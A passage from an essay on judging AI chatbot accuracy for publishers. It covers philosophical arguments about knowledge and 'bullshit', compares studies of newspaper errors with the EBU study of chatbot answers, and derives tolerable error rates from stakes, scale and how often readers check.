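Some philosophers reject this argument entirely. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'Would-Be' Knowledge*, defends the older view that a belief is justified when the evidence makes it likely enough, even in lottery cases. On his view, a ticket holder is justified in believing that she lost, even if she doesn't know it, and our reluctance to say that she knows is a poor guide to what people may rely on.

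Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity to explain the reluctance, but they don't think the law should value knowledge for its own sake. They ask which of two criminal justice systems a parent would choose for her children. System A convicts only on evidence that can give knowledge. System B doesn't require such evidence but is less likely to convict an innocent person. They call a preference for A a kind of "fetishism". An editor would face a similar choice between a system that copies deadlines from council notices and gets one in a hundred wrong, and a system that predicts them from past years and gets one in a thousand wrong. If each error were equally harmful, residents would be better off with the predictions.

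This is a strong reply to any rule that ignores accuracy, though the errors may not do equal harm. The predictions would be wrong in the towns that had changed their dates, and everyone who asked there would get the same wrong answer. Copying mistakes might be scattered, so neighbours could notice them. An editor can take that difference into account without giving knowledge any special value.

Enoch and colleagues still think courts should be wary of bare statistics, for a practical reason they adapt from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. Suppose only ten of the thousand people at a stadium bought tickets. If a court will convict anyone who was there on that figure alone, a man deciding whether to buy a ticket has no reason to, because the court will convict him either way. A public information system could create the same problem. If it stated that a restaurant had failed a hygiene inspection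 because most restaurants on that street had, the owner would have less reason to keep the kitchen clean. This gives an editor a reason to avoid statistical guesses about what particular people have done, but not about postal deadlines.

### Two answers from one model

DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday are a clear case of weak support. Even if one guess had been right, a reader who believed it would have held a belief that was neither sensitive nor safe. The fact that the model was guessing is also enough to explain a wrong answer, and all of this would still be true with greedy decoding.

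Suppose the same model copies the postal-vote deadline from the council's current notice. If the council had chosen another day, the model would probably have copied that instead. If the answer is wrong, someone can look for the cause.

The earlier retrieval example is a harder case, in which one resident in fifty still got a wrong date by chance. That chatbot was like DeRose's newspaper, but with far more bad copies. The table applies the tests to each version, assuming the notice is up to date.

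| Answer | Sensitive? | Safe? | Would an error need explaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday guess, sampled | No | No | No |
| Birthday guess, greedy decoding | No | No | No |
| Copied date, only the wording varies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copied date, 2 per cent chance of drawing a wrong one | Yes | No | No |

Whether an answer passes the tests depends on how it is connected with the fact. The birthday guess fails every test even without a random draw, while the copied date passes them all even when the wording is random. Randomness makes a difference of its own only if the draw can change the date itself and safety or normic support is the right test. In such a case, an operator who accepts either test can switch to greedy decoding, so the randomness would be a reason to change a setting without ruling out language models as a kind.

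An editor has to test whether a model follows the record. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that language models can be confident and accurate when they receive true evidence, but respond inconsistently when the evidence conflicts. A model's answer could therefore stop following the record if a search finds both this year's notice and last year's. One simple check is to change the date in a test copy of the notice and see whether the answer changes too.

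Readers usually can't make that check, and a guessed date looks the same as a copied one. According to *Semantic Knowledge Technologies* (2026), nothing in a language model's output points to anything that supports it. The paper proposes a different kind of model, which could assert only claims in an external store of knowledge, but leaves open whether such a model would be fluent enough to use. A link to the council's notice is a more modest remedy, provided the answer came from that notice.

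### The argument that models are indifferent to truth

Another argument for the categorical judgement concerns the source of the statement. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say without caring whether it is true. It differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is correct. They say that developers designed the system to produce convincing text, and that it can't care about truth because it can't care about anything. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* project reports that many philosophers take a similar view.

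Like language models, thermometers don't care about truth, but people rely on them because the reading changes with the temperature. Hicks and his co-authors anticipate a version of this reply. They agree that a rock isn't a bullshitter, but answer that ChatGPT is different because it produces text that looks like someone's statement. That resemblance is a good reason to worry that readers will trust ChatGPT too much, but it doesn't show that its answers are unconnected with the facts. They also accept that a bullshitter can be more accurate than chance. A model doesn't care about truth whether it copies a deadline from a notice or guesses a birthday, but only the copied deadline depends on the facts.

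*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to training instead. On this account, a system bullshits, with or without intentions, if its training rewards it for sounding convincing regardless of accuracy. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewarding accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes a "Bullshit Index" to measure how indifferent a model is to truth. If indifference comes in degrees, an editor can compare systems by how indifferent they are, as she would under a graded judgement.

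The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent, or even say things in the ordinary sense, so she defines bullshitting by what the system does. A model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. She thinks language models do this by default, but that checking the answer before it appears, or giving the reader a statement retrieved from an outside source, would end the bullshitting.

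In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a fall in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and photographers. When she repeated the question in November, it replied that no such incident was documented. Other users could still obtain invented stories, so the example is better as an illustration of what a check might achieve than as evidence that ChatGPT had one.

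Fisher sets a lower standard than an editor would have to. She accepts that a system could consult poor sources, publish falsehoods and still not be bullshitting, as long as it took some account of truth. A chatbot that faithfully restated last year's notice would meet her standard.

### What "probably" changes

The lottery problem arises only for plain statements. Smith points out that a ticket holder can know from the odds alone that her ticket very likely lost. If she says only that, she hasn't claimed that it lost, and she isn't mistaken if it won. A service that told all million holders "your ticket has almost certainly lost" would tell none of them anything false, and the winner would still have a reason to check.

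A chatbot can hedge in the same way. In the original postal-vote example, it could say that the deadline is probably 3 May, which would give the resident a reason to ring the council. But the hedge is only as reliable as the model's calibration. Hedging would not have justified the birthday guess, because the model had no better grounds for "probably 3 July" than for "3 July". It should have said that it didn't know.

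Adding "probably" to every answer would not work either. DeRose notes that the word seems unnecessary when someone reports a score from a newspaper, even though newspapers make mistakes. If a chatbot adds "probably" to both copied dates and guesses, a resident can't tell which answers she needs to check.

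## Comparing error rates with newspapers and search engines

To make a graded judgement, an editor needs the system's error rate and the error rate of whatever readers would use instead. Researchers have measured newspaper errors since 1936, and broadcasters and reporters have now begun to test chatbots. In the largest American newspaper study, 61 per cent of stories contained an error. In a 2025 study by public broadcasters, 45 per cent of chatbot answers about the news had a significant problem. The two studies counted different things, so an editor can't conclude from these figures that chatbots do better than newspapers.

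### What newspapers get wrong

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 stories from three Minneapolis daily newspapers. He mailed them to people named in the stories and asked them to point out any mistakes. He received 591 replies, in which people reported an average of 0.77 errors per story and at least one error in 46 per cent of stories.

Later researchers kept his method, and in 1967 Fred Berry added a second category. Besides factual errors, such as wrong names, dates and addresses, he counted subjective errors, which are technically correct but misleading, such as an exaggerated emphasis or a missing fact. The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces a table of eight such studies from 1936 to 2005, in which 41 to 61 per cent of stories had errors.

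The highest figure comes from *Accuracy Matters* (2005), by Scott Maier of the University of Oregon. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that he sent out 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers and got 3,287 back, a response rate of 68 per cent. Respondents found factual errors in 48 per cent of the stories, or 61 per cent when subjective errors are included.

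Other accounts describe the study differently. Maier mentions 22 newspapers and an error rate of just over 59 per cent in *Let's Talk*, published in Nieman Reports. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) also gives 22 newspapers, in 20 markets. The 14 papers appear to be part of this wider project, which Maier ran with Philip Meyer. Meyer sorted the errors differently, so his totals differ slightly from Maier's.

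*More errors in US newspapers* (Neue Zürcher Zeitung, 2006) makes a more serious mistake by treating the whole 61 per cent as factual errors. It concludes that American journalists had become less accurate since Charnley found 46 per cent. Charnley counted factual errors, so his figure is better compared with Maier's 48 per cent, which is almost the same.

The people who replied to Maier also rated each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and factual errors averaged 2.8. The table shows some of the errors they reported.

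| Error | Share of stories (per cent) | Average severity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | 27.9 | 3.0 |
| Misquotation | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong headline | 14.7 | 3.1 |
| Wrong number | 12.9 | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| Wrong name | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Wrong date | 2.2 | 3.1 |

For an editor deciding whether a chatbot may announce postal-vote deadlines, the last row is more useful than the 61 per cent figure. About one story in 45 contained a wrong date. The error rate may be higher among stories that gave dates, since a story without a date could not get one wrong.

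### Who decides what counts as an error

Someone who spoke at a council meeting usually knows whether a newspaper quoted her correctly, and asking her takes little effort. But she may have wanted a more flattering story, and she can't check parts about other people.

Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, showed that the measured error rate depends heavily on who is asked. People cited in 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California, found errors in 47 per cent of the stories. He then took 200 of these complaints, excluding those about headlines, to the reporters who had written the stories, and they rejected 78 per cent. The reporters accepted 46 per cent of the complaints about facts but only 5 per cent of those about omissions, misquotations and emphasis.

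In Tillinghast's data, reporters accepted about 44 complaints. Even if each concerned a different story, they admitted errors in no more than 16 per cent of the 270 stories, which is less than the two in ten he concludes they would admit. For the same newspapers in the same month, the error rate is either 47 per cent or at most 16 per cent, depending on who judges. The true rate is probably in between, because reporters have reasons to deny mistakes. Those over 35 accepted 40 per cent of complaints, while younger ones accepted only 14 per cent.

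People cited in a story can also be too generous. William Blankenburg found in the late 1960s that they were less critical of reporters they knew personally. Nobody knows what the people who never replied would have said. In Maier's study, the 61 per cent would fall to 42 if none of them had reported errors, and rise to 73 if all of them had.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by checking stories against official records, but only for facts that someone has recorded, and the records can be wrong too. In Ireland in 2009, researchers used both approaches. They checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54 per cent). In their separate survey of 134 people cited in stories, only 3.4 per cent rated the errors they found as serious or very serious, so newspapers can make many errors but few serious ones.

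### Other countries and wire services

Porlezza and his co-authors repeated Maier's survey in Europe in 2008. They found factual errors in 60 per cent of 504 Swiss stories and 52 per cent of 154 Italian ones. They treat the Italian result as exploratory because only 15 per cent of the Italians replied. They also warn against concluding that Swiss newspapers are worse than American ones. The people cited in Swiss stories may be less willing to overlook small mistakes, and they rated the errors they found as slightly less severe than the Americans did, at 2.5 on average.

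These surveys provide little evidence about wire services, the agencies that supply stories to many newspapers at once. The European survey excluded wire stories. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era*, cite a 1999 study by the German researcher Barbara Baerns, who found that about 90 per cent of the news from agencies was correct. She studied news about a German safety review of contraceptive pills, so the figure may not apply to agency news in general. The implied error rate of about 10 per cent also can't be compared with Maier's 48 per cent, because she did not ask people cited in the stories to look for mistakes.

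Baerns also found that newspapers repeated the agencies' errors instead of correcting them. If fifty newspapers print the same mistaken agency report, a chatbot that searches the web before answering will find fifty pages that agree. Neither the chatbot nor an editor who counts matching pages will notice the error.

### The broadcasters' test of chatbots

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a BBC-led study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. In May and June of that year, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by the public, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trick the chatbots.

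All four products could search the web. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own reporting where possible, and lifted the technical blocks that normally stopped chatbots from accessing it. The study therefore mostly tested retrieval-augmented generation. The broadcasters considered including Google's AI Overviews, but these often did not appear for news questions.

A total of 271 journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without being told which product had generated them. The main figures exclude a further 353 answers to local questions, which bring the total above 3,000. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions that the source had not expressed. On each point, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy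 was one that "could materially mislead the reader".

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, and at least one issue of any severity in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and included missing sources and claims that the cited page did not support. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, affected 20 per cent, and missing context affected 14 per cent.

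The EBU also published how many answers received each rating, so factual accuracy can be measured on its own. The last two columns below use those counts and exclude the separate question about direct quotes.

| Product | Any significant issue (per cent) | Significant sourcing issue (per cent) | Significant factual inaccuracy (per cent) | Any factual inaccuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 51 |
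| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 50 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 46 |

Gemini did worst by far on the overall measure but had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. An editor might have chosen it if only factual accuracy mattered, but would have ruled it out if readers needed to be able to check the answer.

The rate of significant issues varied at least as much by question as by product. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47 per cent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing as news came in. Some chatbots named Francis as the current Pope in late May 2025, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death. Giving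 last year's postal-vote deadline would be the same kind of error.

#### How far the results can be trusted

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. It compared only its own answers from the two rounds and found that the share with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could easily be chance. The comparison may hide some of the improvement because the first round used paid versions of three of the four products, but it may also exaggerate the improvement because the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

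An AI company could fairly object that the journalists who judged the answers had an interest in the result. The report of the findings also calls on regulators to act and on AI companies to give publishers more control over their work. As precautions, the broadcasters did not tell the journalists which product they were judging, and had other staff check every significant issue they recorded. But the journalists knew that a chatbot had written the answers, and they had no newspaper stories mixed in for comparison. Journalists looking for a chatbot's mistakes may read more strictly than they would read a colleague's work.

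A company could also object that the tested products are out of date. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o during the test, and OpenAI had replaced that model by the time the results came out in October 2025. The study is good evidence about free chatbots in mid-2025, but an editor shouldn't use its 45 per cent figure as the error rate of a system she is considering now.

The broadcasters said in EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that they were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. The following summer, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) quoted the October 2025 figures in a report on the broadcasters' latest appeal to policymakers.

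### Chatbots against search engines

The broadcasters did not test what people would have found by searching for themselves. In 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, put questions to both popular chatbots and search engines. They based the questions on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

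This test is more useful to an editor than the newspaper and broadcaster studies in one respect, because it gave the same questions to chatbots and to the search engines they might replace. If her readers would otherwise use a search engine, she needs to know how the two compare, and a chatbot that sometimes repeats a falsehood could still be an improvement.

The chatbots did better than the summaries, although language models write both. A critic who rejected every system that uses stochastic generation would therefore have rejected the best performer in this test. The difference must come from something else, such as which pages each system reads or how much it checks before answering.

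All the test questions concerned foreign propaganda, which AI companies have had particular reason to prepare for, so a chatbot that can spot a Russian hoax may still get a bus timetable wrong. Also, a search engine returns a page of links rather than a single answer, so anyone grading it has to decide how many misleading links count as a failure and whether a reader would have clicked on them.

A chatbot can also mislead when its facts are right. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. Newspaper researchers would classify many of these failures as subjective errors.

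### Why 45 and 61 per cent can't be compared

The newspaper and broadcaster studies differ in almost every way that affects an error rate.

| | Maier's newspaper study | EBU chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | Newspaper stories | Answers to questions |
| Who judged | People cited in the story | Journalists at public broadcasters |
| What counted as an error | Any factual or subjective error, however small | Only significant issues, but including poor sourcing |
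| Choice of material | Local news and features that the papers had published | 30 questions that people often searched for |
| Headline result | 61 per cent | 45 per cent |

Changing only how serious an error must be to count could reverse the ranking. Maier's 61 per cent for newspapers includes misspelled words, while the 45 per cent for chatbots leaves out every minor issue. Counting minor issues in the chatbot answers too raises their figure to 81 per cent, and the newspapers then seem to do better. But the 81 per cent includes poor sourcing, and Maier did not ask whether a story's claims matched the documents it cited.

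The figures are closer when sourcing is left out and only the facts are judged. The journalists found some factual inaccuracy, minor or significant, in 1,304 of the 2,709 chatbot answers, or 48 per cent. Maier's figure for factual errors in newspaper stories is also 48 per cent. The match is a coincidence, and it doesn't show that chatbots and newspapers are equally accurate, because different people still judged them by different standards. Tillinghast's reporters and the people they quoted disagreed by a factor of about three over the same stories, so a change of judge is enough to move the figure a long way in either direction.

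The tasks also differ. A local reporter often has to establish facts that nobody has published, by going to a meeting or telephoning a witness, while the chatbots were mostly restating facts that journalists had already published. Restating should be easier, so an equal error rate would count against the chatbots. The scoring is also biased in the chatbots' favour, because a journalist who checks an answer against published reports will mark it as correct even if it repeats a figure that a newspaper misreported.

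### From errors per claim to errors per story

Two equally careful writers can differ greatly in the share of their stories that contain errors if one writes longer stories. Suppose that 2 per cent of each writer's claims are false, and that each claim's chance of being false doesn't depend on the others. Each claim is true with probability 0.98, so all the claims in a 20-claim story are true with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67. About 33 per cent of such stories therefore contain at least one error, compared with 2 per cent of stories that make a single claim.

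If a share p of claims is false and a story makes n claims, the share of stories with an error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives the result for a short answer, a typical news story and a long one.

| False claims | 5 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 23 per cent | 64 per cent | 87 per cent |

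A company could describe the system in the middle row as "98 per cent accurate", and a critic could describe the same system as "wrong in a third of stories".

The formula can also be used to estimate the error rate per claim. If 48 per cent of newspaper stories contain a factual error and each makes 20 claims, about 3 per cent of the claims are false. If 48 per cent of chatbot answers contain a factual error and each makes five claims, about 12 per cent of the claims are false. These claim counts are invented, since neither study counted claims, but the example shows that one source could be four times as likely as the other to get any particular fact wrong, even if both have the same 48 per cent rate.

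In Tillinghast's results, people found errors in 40 per cent of newspaper stories shorter than 10 inches of column and in 63 per cent of those longer than 20. If a story has a 40 per cent chance of containing an error, the formula gives a 64 per cent chance for one twice as long.

#### When errors come in clusters

Errors usually cluster, although the formula assumes that they are spread evenly. A reporter who misunderstands a budget may get six figures wrong in one story and none in the next. In the extreme case, 2 per cent of stories could be entirely false and the rest perfect. The error rate per claim would still be 2 per cent, but only 2 per cent of stories would contain an error, instead of 33 per cent.

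The newspaper studies show how much errors cluster, because they give both the average number of errors per story and the share of stories with at least one. Maier's stories averaged 1.36 errors. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 74 per cent of stories would have contained at least one, but only 61 per cent did. For Charnley's average of 0.77 errors, the expected share is 54 per cent and the actual share was 46 per cent. All eight studies in Stray's table show the same pattern. The simple formula therefore somewhat overestimates the share of faulty stories, so an editor who wants that figure should count the stories directly.

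Chatbot errors probably cluster too. If a search returns last year's council notice, the chatbot may give the wrong deadline, office hours and address in the same answer. This could be better or worse for readers than scattered errors, because fewer of them receive a faulty answer, but each faulty answer contains more errors.

### What a fair comparison would need

An editor can run her own comparison on the kind of question she needs answered. For postal votes, she could collect real questions from residents of many towns and compare the answers she finds using the chatbot, a search engine and the local newspaper's published coverage. The questions should include some from towns that have recently changed their postal voting dates, because the usual answer is wrong there. She should also record the test date and the chatbot's version, since an update can change the results.

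Her checkers should then break each answer into separate claims, such as the deadline, the address and who may apply, and compare each claim with the council's own records. Using published reports instead would hide any mistake that the chatbot had copied from them. The checkers should not know where an answer came from. They might guess from the writing style, so it helps to copy the claims into a plain list first. Two people should judge each claim separately, and she should report how often they disagreed.

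They also need one scale of severity for every answer. A misspelled street name and a deadline that is a week late are both errors, but only the second could keep someone from voting. Missing information has to count as well, or a chatbot could improve its score by saying less. The editor should record refusals separately, because they are neither correct nor false answers. This rarely came up for the broadcasters, since the chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

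A small test won't be enough if both error rates are low. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a source with 2 per cent false claims from one with 4 per cent, she would need about 1,100 claims from each. If errors cluster by town, she would need more claims, and adding towns would help more than adding claims about the same town.

Few newsrooms could do this for every system they use, but they could continuously check a small sample. In his review of the newspaper studies, Stray proposed that a newsroom publishing 1,000 stories a month check two a day. He put the margin of error for one month at about 10 percentage points. It is closer to 12 when half the stories contain an error, but it shrinks as more months are included. The same staff could check a few chatbot answers each day by the same rules, so the editor could compare the two error rates.

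## Setting an error threshold from stakes, scale and checking

Once an editor has measured a system's error rate, she needs a tolerable rate to compare it with. It is better to work that rate out from the harm that errors do and the harm that readers already suffer from their current sources. A round number such as 1 per cent would be hard to defend.

### Deriving the rate

The expected harm from a system is the product of four numbers:

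expected harm = answers × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

The error rate here is the share of answers that are wrong. A reader catches an error if she discovers it before acting on it. Severity is the average harm from an uncaught error, in a unit such as hours lost. The editor does the same calculation for whatever readers would otherwise use. The tolerable error rate is the one that makes the two totals equal.

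Suppose people ask 10,000 questions a year about a library's opening hours. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) They now use map listings and old web pages, which are wrong 4 per cent of the time. In four out of five of those cases, they don't discover the error until they reach a locked door, and they lose half an hour. In total, they lose 160 hours a year (10,000 × 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.5). If they would catch a chatbot's errors equally often, its tolerable error rate is also 4 per cent.

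But a chatbot may save time. If looking up the hours takes two minutes longer than asking, the look-ups add 333 hours to the present total, bringing it to 493. A chatbot would have to get about 12 per cent of answers wrong to take up as much of people's time. An editor might still reject the chatbot, because a few people would lose half an hour so that everyone else could save two minutes.

For a high-stakes case, suppose parents ask a chatbot 10,000 questions a year about how much fever medicine to give a child. Without it, they would read the leaflet in the box, which they misread once in 200 times. They notice 40 per cent of those mistakes, but would notice only 10 per cent of the chatbot's. One uncaught error in 50 puts a child in hospital. The leaflet would then lead to 0.6 hospital visits a year (10,000 × 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.02). To do no worse, the chatbot must be wrong on at most one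 answer in 300.

A chatbot with a 3 per cent error rate would therefore be good enough for the library, but for the medicine it would cause 5.4 hospital visits, nine times as many as the leaflet would.

The second threshold is so low because the leaflet is good and parents would miss most of the chatbot's errors. Severity does not affect it, since it is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Severity matters when the two sources make different kinds of mistake, for example if parents misreading the leaflet give the dose for the next age group while the chatbot is sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. It also limits how many errors saving time can justify, because few people would accept an extra hospital visit to save parents two minutes each.

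The result depends heavily on what readers would do without the system. Some parents have thrown the leaflet away. If those parents would otherwise guess, and be wrong 5 per cent of the time, the tolerable error rate for them rises to 3.3 per cent and the same chatbot becomes acceptable.

An editor should also measure what people do with the system, because a good model doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

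### Is a system that is right 95 per cent of the time more dangerous?

We can use the formula to test Bender's claim that a system that is right 95 per cent of the time is arguably more dangerous than one that is right half the time. Suppose equal numbers of people use the two systems and the errors are equally severe. In 1,000 answers, the poorer system makes 500 errors and the better one makes 50. Even if readers catch none of the 50, the poorer system does less harm only if they catch more than 450 of its 500 errors, or 90 per cent. If they catch a fifth of the 50, they must catch more than 92 per cent of the 500.

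An experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026) suggests that people catch far fewer. They gave 359 people seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let two-thirds of the participants consult a chatbot secretly set to give that answer about half the time. People who consulted it rejected only 20 per cent of its wrong answers. Dolan (2026) describes a later experiment in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. Participants in that experiment who earned a bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers.

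Even this chatbot didn't lower people's scores overall. They solved 71 per cent of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one, which averages about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. It did make them overconfident, though. Readers can look up a deadline, unlike the answer to a logic puzzle. They might also be more careful than the participants were, because a public service that was wrong half the time would soon become known for it, but they would have to be very careful to reach 90 per cent.

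#### When accuracy attracts more readers

Bender's claim looks stronger if a better system attracts more users. If the better system makes a tenth as many errors per user and readers catch the same share of errors from both systems, it leaves more errors uncaught once it has more than ten times as many users.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker response. In the experiment, 577 people saw an AI tool that drew diagrams and got 10, 30 or 50 per cent of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively, so cutting the error rate from 50 to 10 per cent raised bids by less than a third. But this was a single session with a new tool, and people may abandon a bad service altogether over several years.

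Suppose people use a chatbot more when it is more accurate. A thousand residents need the postal-vote deadline, and the council's notice misleads 1 per cent of its readers. If a chatbot is wrong half the time, only 50 residents use it and 25 are misinformed. The other 950 read the notice, which misleads about 10 of them, for a total of about 35. If a chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time, all thousand use it and 50 are misinformed. The more accurate chatbot does more harm, as Bender fears, because it draws people away from a better source. If the notice misled 10 per cent of its readers, the totals would be 120 with the poor chatbot and still 50 with the good one. An editor should therefore compare a chatbot mainly with the source its readers would give up, rather than with a worse chatbot.

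Evidence supports Bender's claim that people scrutinise reliable systems less. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI made less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. The recruiters had skill of their own that they could neglect by relying on the AI, whereas a resident can't work out a council's deadline by thinking harder.

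The recruiters' case is closer to that of an editor's own staff. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. An employee who approves every answer from a 99 per cent accurate system will be right 99 per cent of the time. If an editor's threshold assumes that staff catch most errors before publication, she should retest that assumption whenever the system improves.

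### How often readers check

People say they check AI answers quite often. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least sometimes, though "sometimes" can mean once a month. In the survey for *Alignment Debt* (2025), 85 per cent said they compared AI output with outside sources. However, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people reported checking a moderate amount and did not check systematically.

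Records of people's behaviour show much less checking. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and the students still clicked on at most about 12 per cent of any system's references.

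The gap between the surveys and the browsing records is wide enough that an editor shouldn't use survey answers to estimate how many errors readers catch. The 1 per cent figure from the browsing records doesn't measure this either. Some readers already know enough to spot a mistake, and others run a second search, which Pew did not count as a click on a source. Readers who open a page may still miss the error.

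An average rate of checking can also hide two different groups. In the experiment for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources other than the chatbot for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. If half of an editor's readers always check and half never do, the first group's checking doesn't protect the second. The editor could set the error threshold to suit the readers who never check, particularly when an error would be serious.

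A label such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't justify a lower estimate of uncaught errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. An editor can measure the effect of her own label by giving volunteers answers with some planted errors, counting how many errors they catch, and telling them afterwards which answers were false. Until then, she should assume most errors get through.

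### The argument from scale

Even a low error rate can produce many errors when a system is used at large scale. A *New York Times* article on AI Overviews, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, relied on a test in which the startup Oumi found 9 per cent of the answers wrong. Since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article concluded that AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

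Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9 per cent of that is about 51 million. That total would apply only if every search produced an AI Overview. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American queries in March and April 2026, and 13.7 per cent returned one. At that rate, the total is about 7 million an hour.

The 13.7 per cent is uncertain. Half the queries were about sport, which rarely produced an AI Overview, while questions produced one 65 per cent of the time. Counting repeated queries only once raises the share to 16 per cent, or 8.2 million errors an hour. Pew Research Center found summaries on 18 per cent of its panel's searches a year earlier, which would give 9.2 million. The share may also have grown since the spring. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports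 that AI Overviews rose from about 27 per cent of the brand-name searches it tracked to more than 80 per cent in late September. Southern's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* (2026) describes the same spread. The total also leaves out Google's separate AI Mode, which accounted for 6.8 per cent of searches in one company's October data, according to Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026).

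The estimate of 7 million also applies American figures to the whole world and assumes that AI Overviews are wrong as often on real searches as on Oumi's test questions. Google disputes this, saying the test contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi used AI to mark the answers, so some marks may be wrong too. A wrong answer does harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it.

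An editor cannot judge whether the error rate is too high from the total number of errors alone, even if that total is exact. She has to compare it with the number of errors people would encounter without the system, and both totals grow with the number of answers. If people would otherwise read ordinary search results that misled them equally often, removing AI Overviews would still leave 7 million errors an hour. A small library and Google should therefore tolerate the same error rate for the same question if their readers have the same alternatives.

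Scale affects how much a publisher should spend on reducing errors. Cutting the rate from 9 to 8 per cent would prevent about 780,000 errors an hour on the lower estimate, so improvements too expensive for a library are cheap for Google.

### One error told to millions

Scale also matters when everyone receives the same error. Suppose 100 newspapers with 10,000 readers each report a fact, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average, 10,000 of the million readers are misinformed. The average is the same if all million instead rely on one system that gives everyone the same answer and has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

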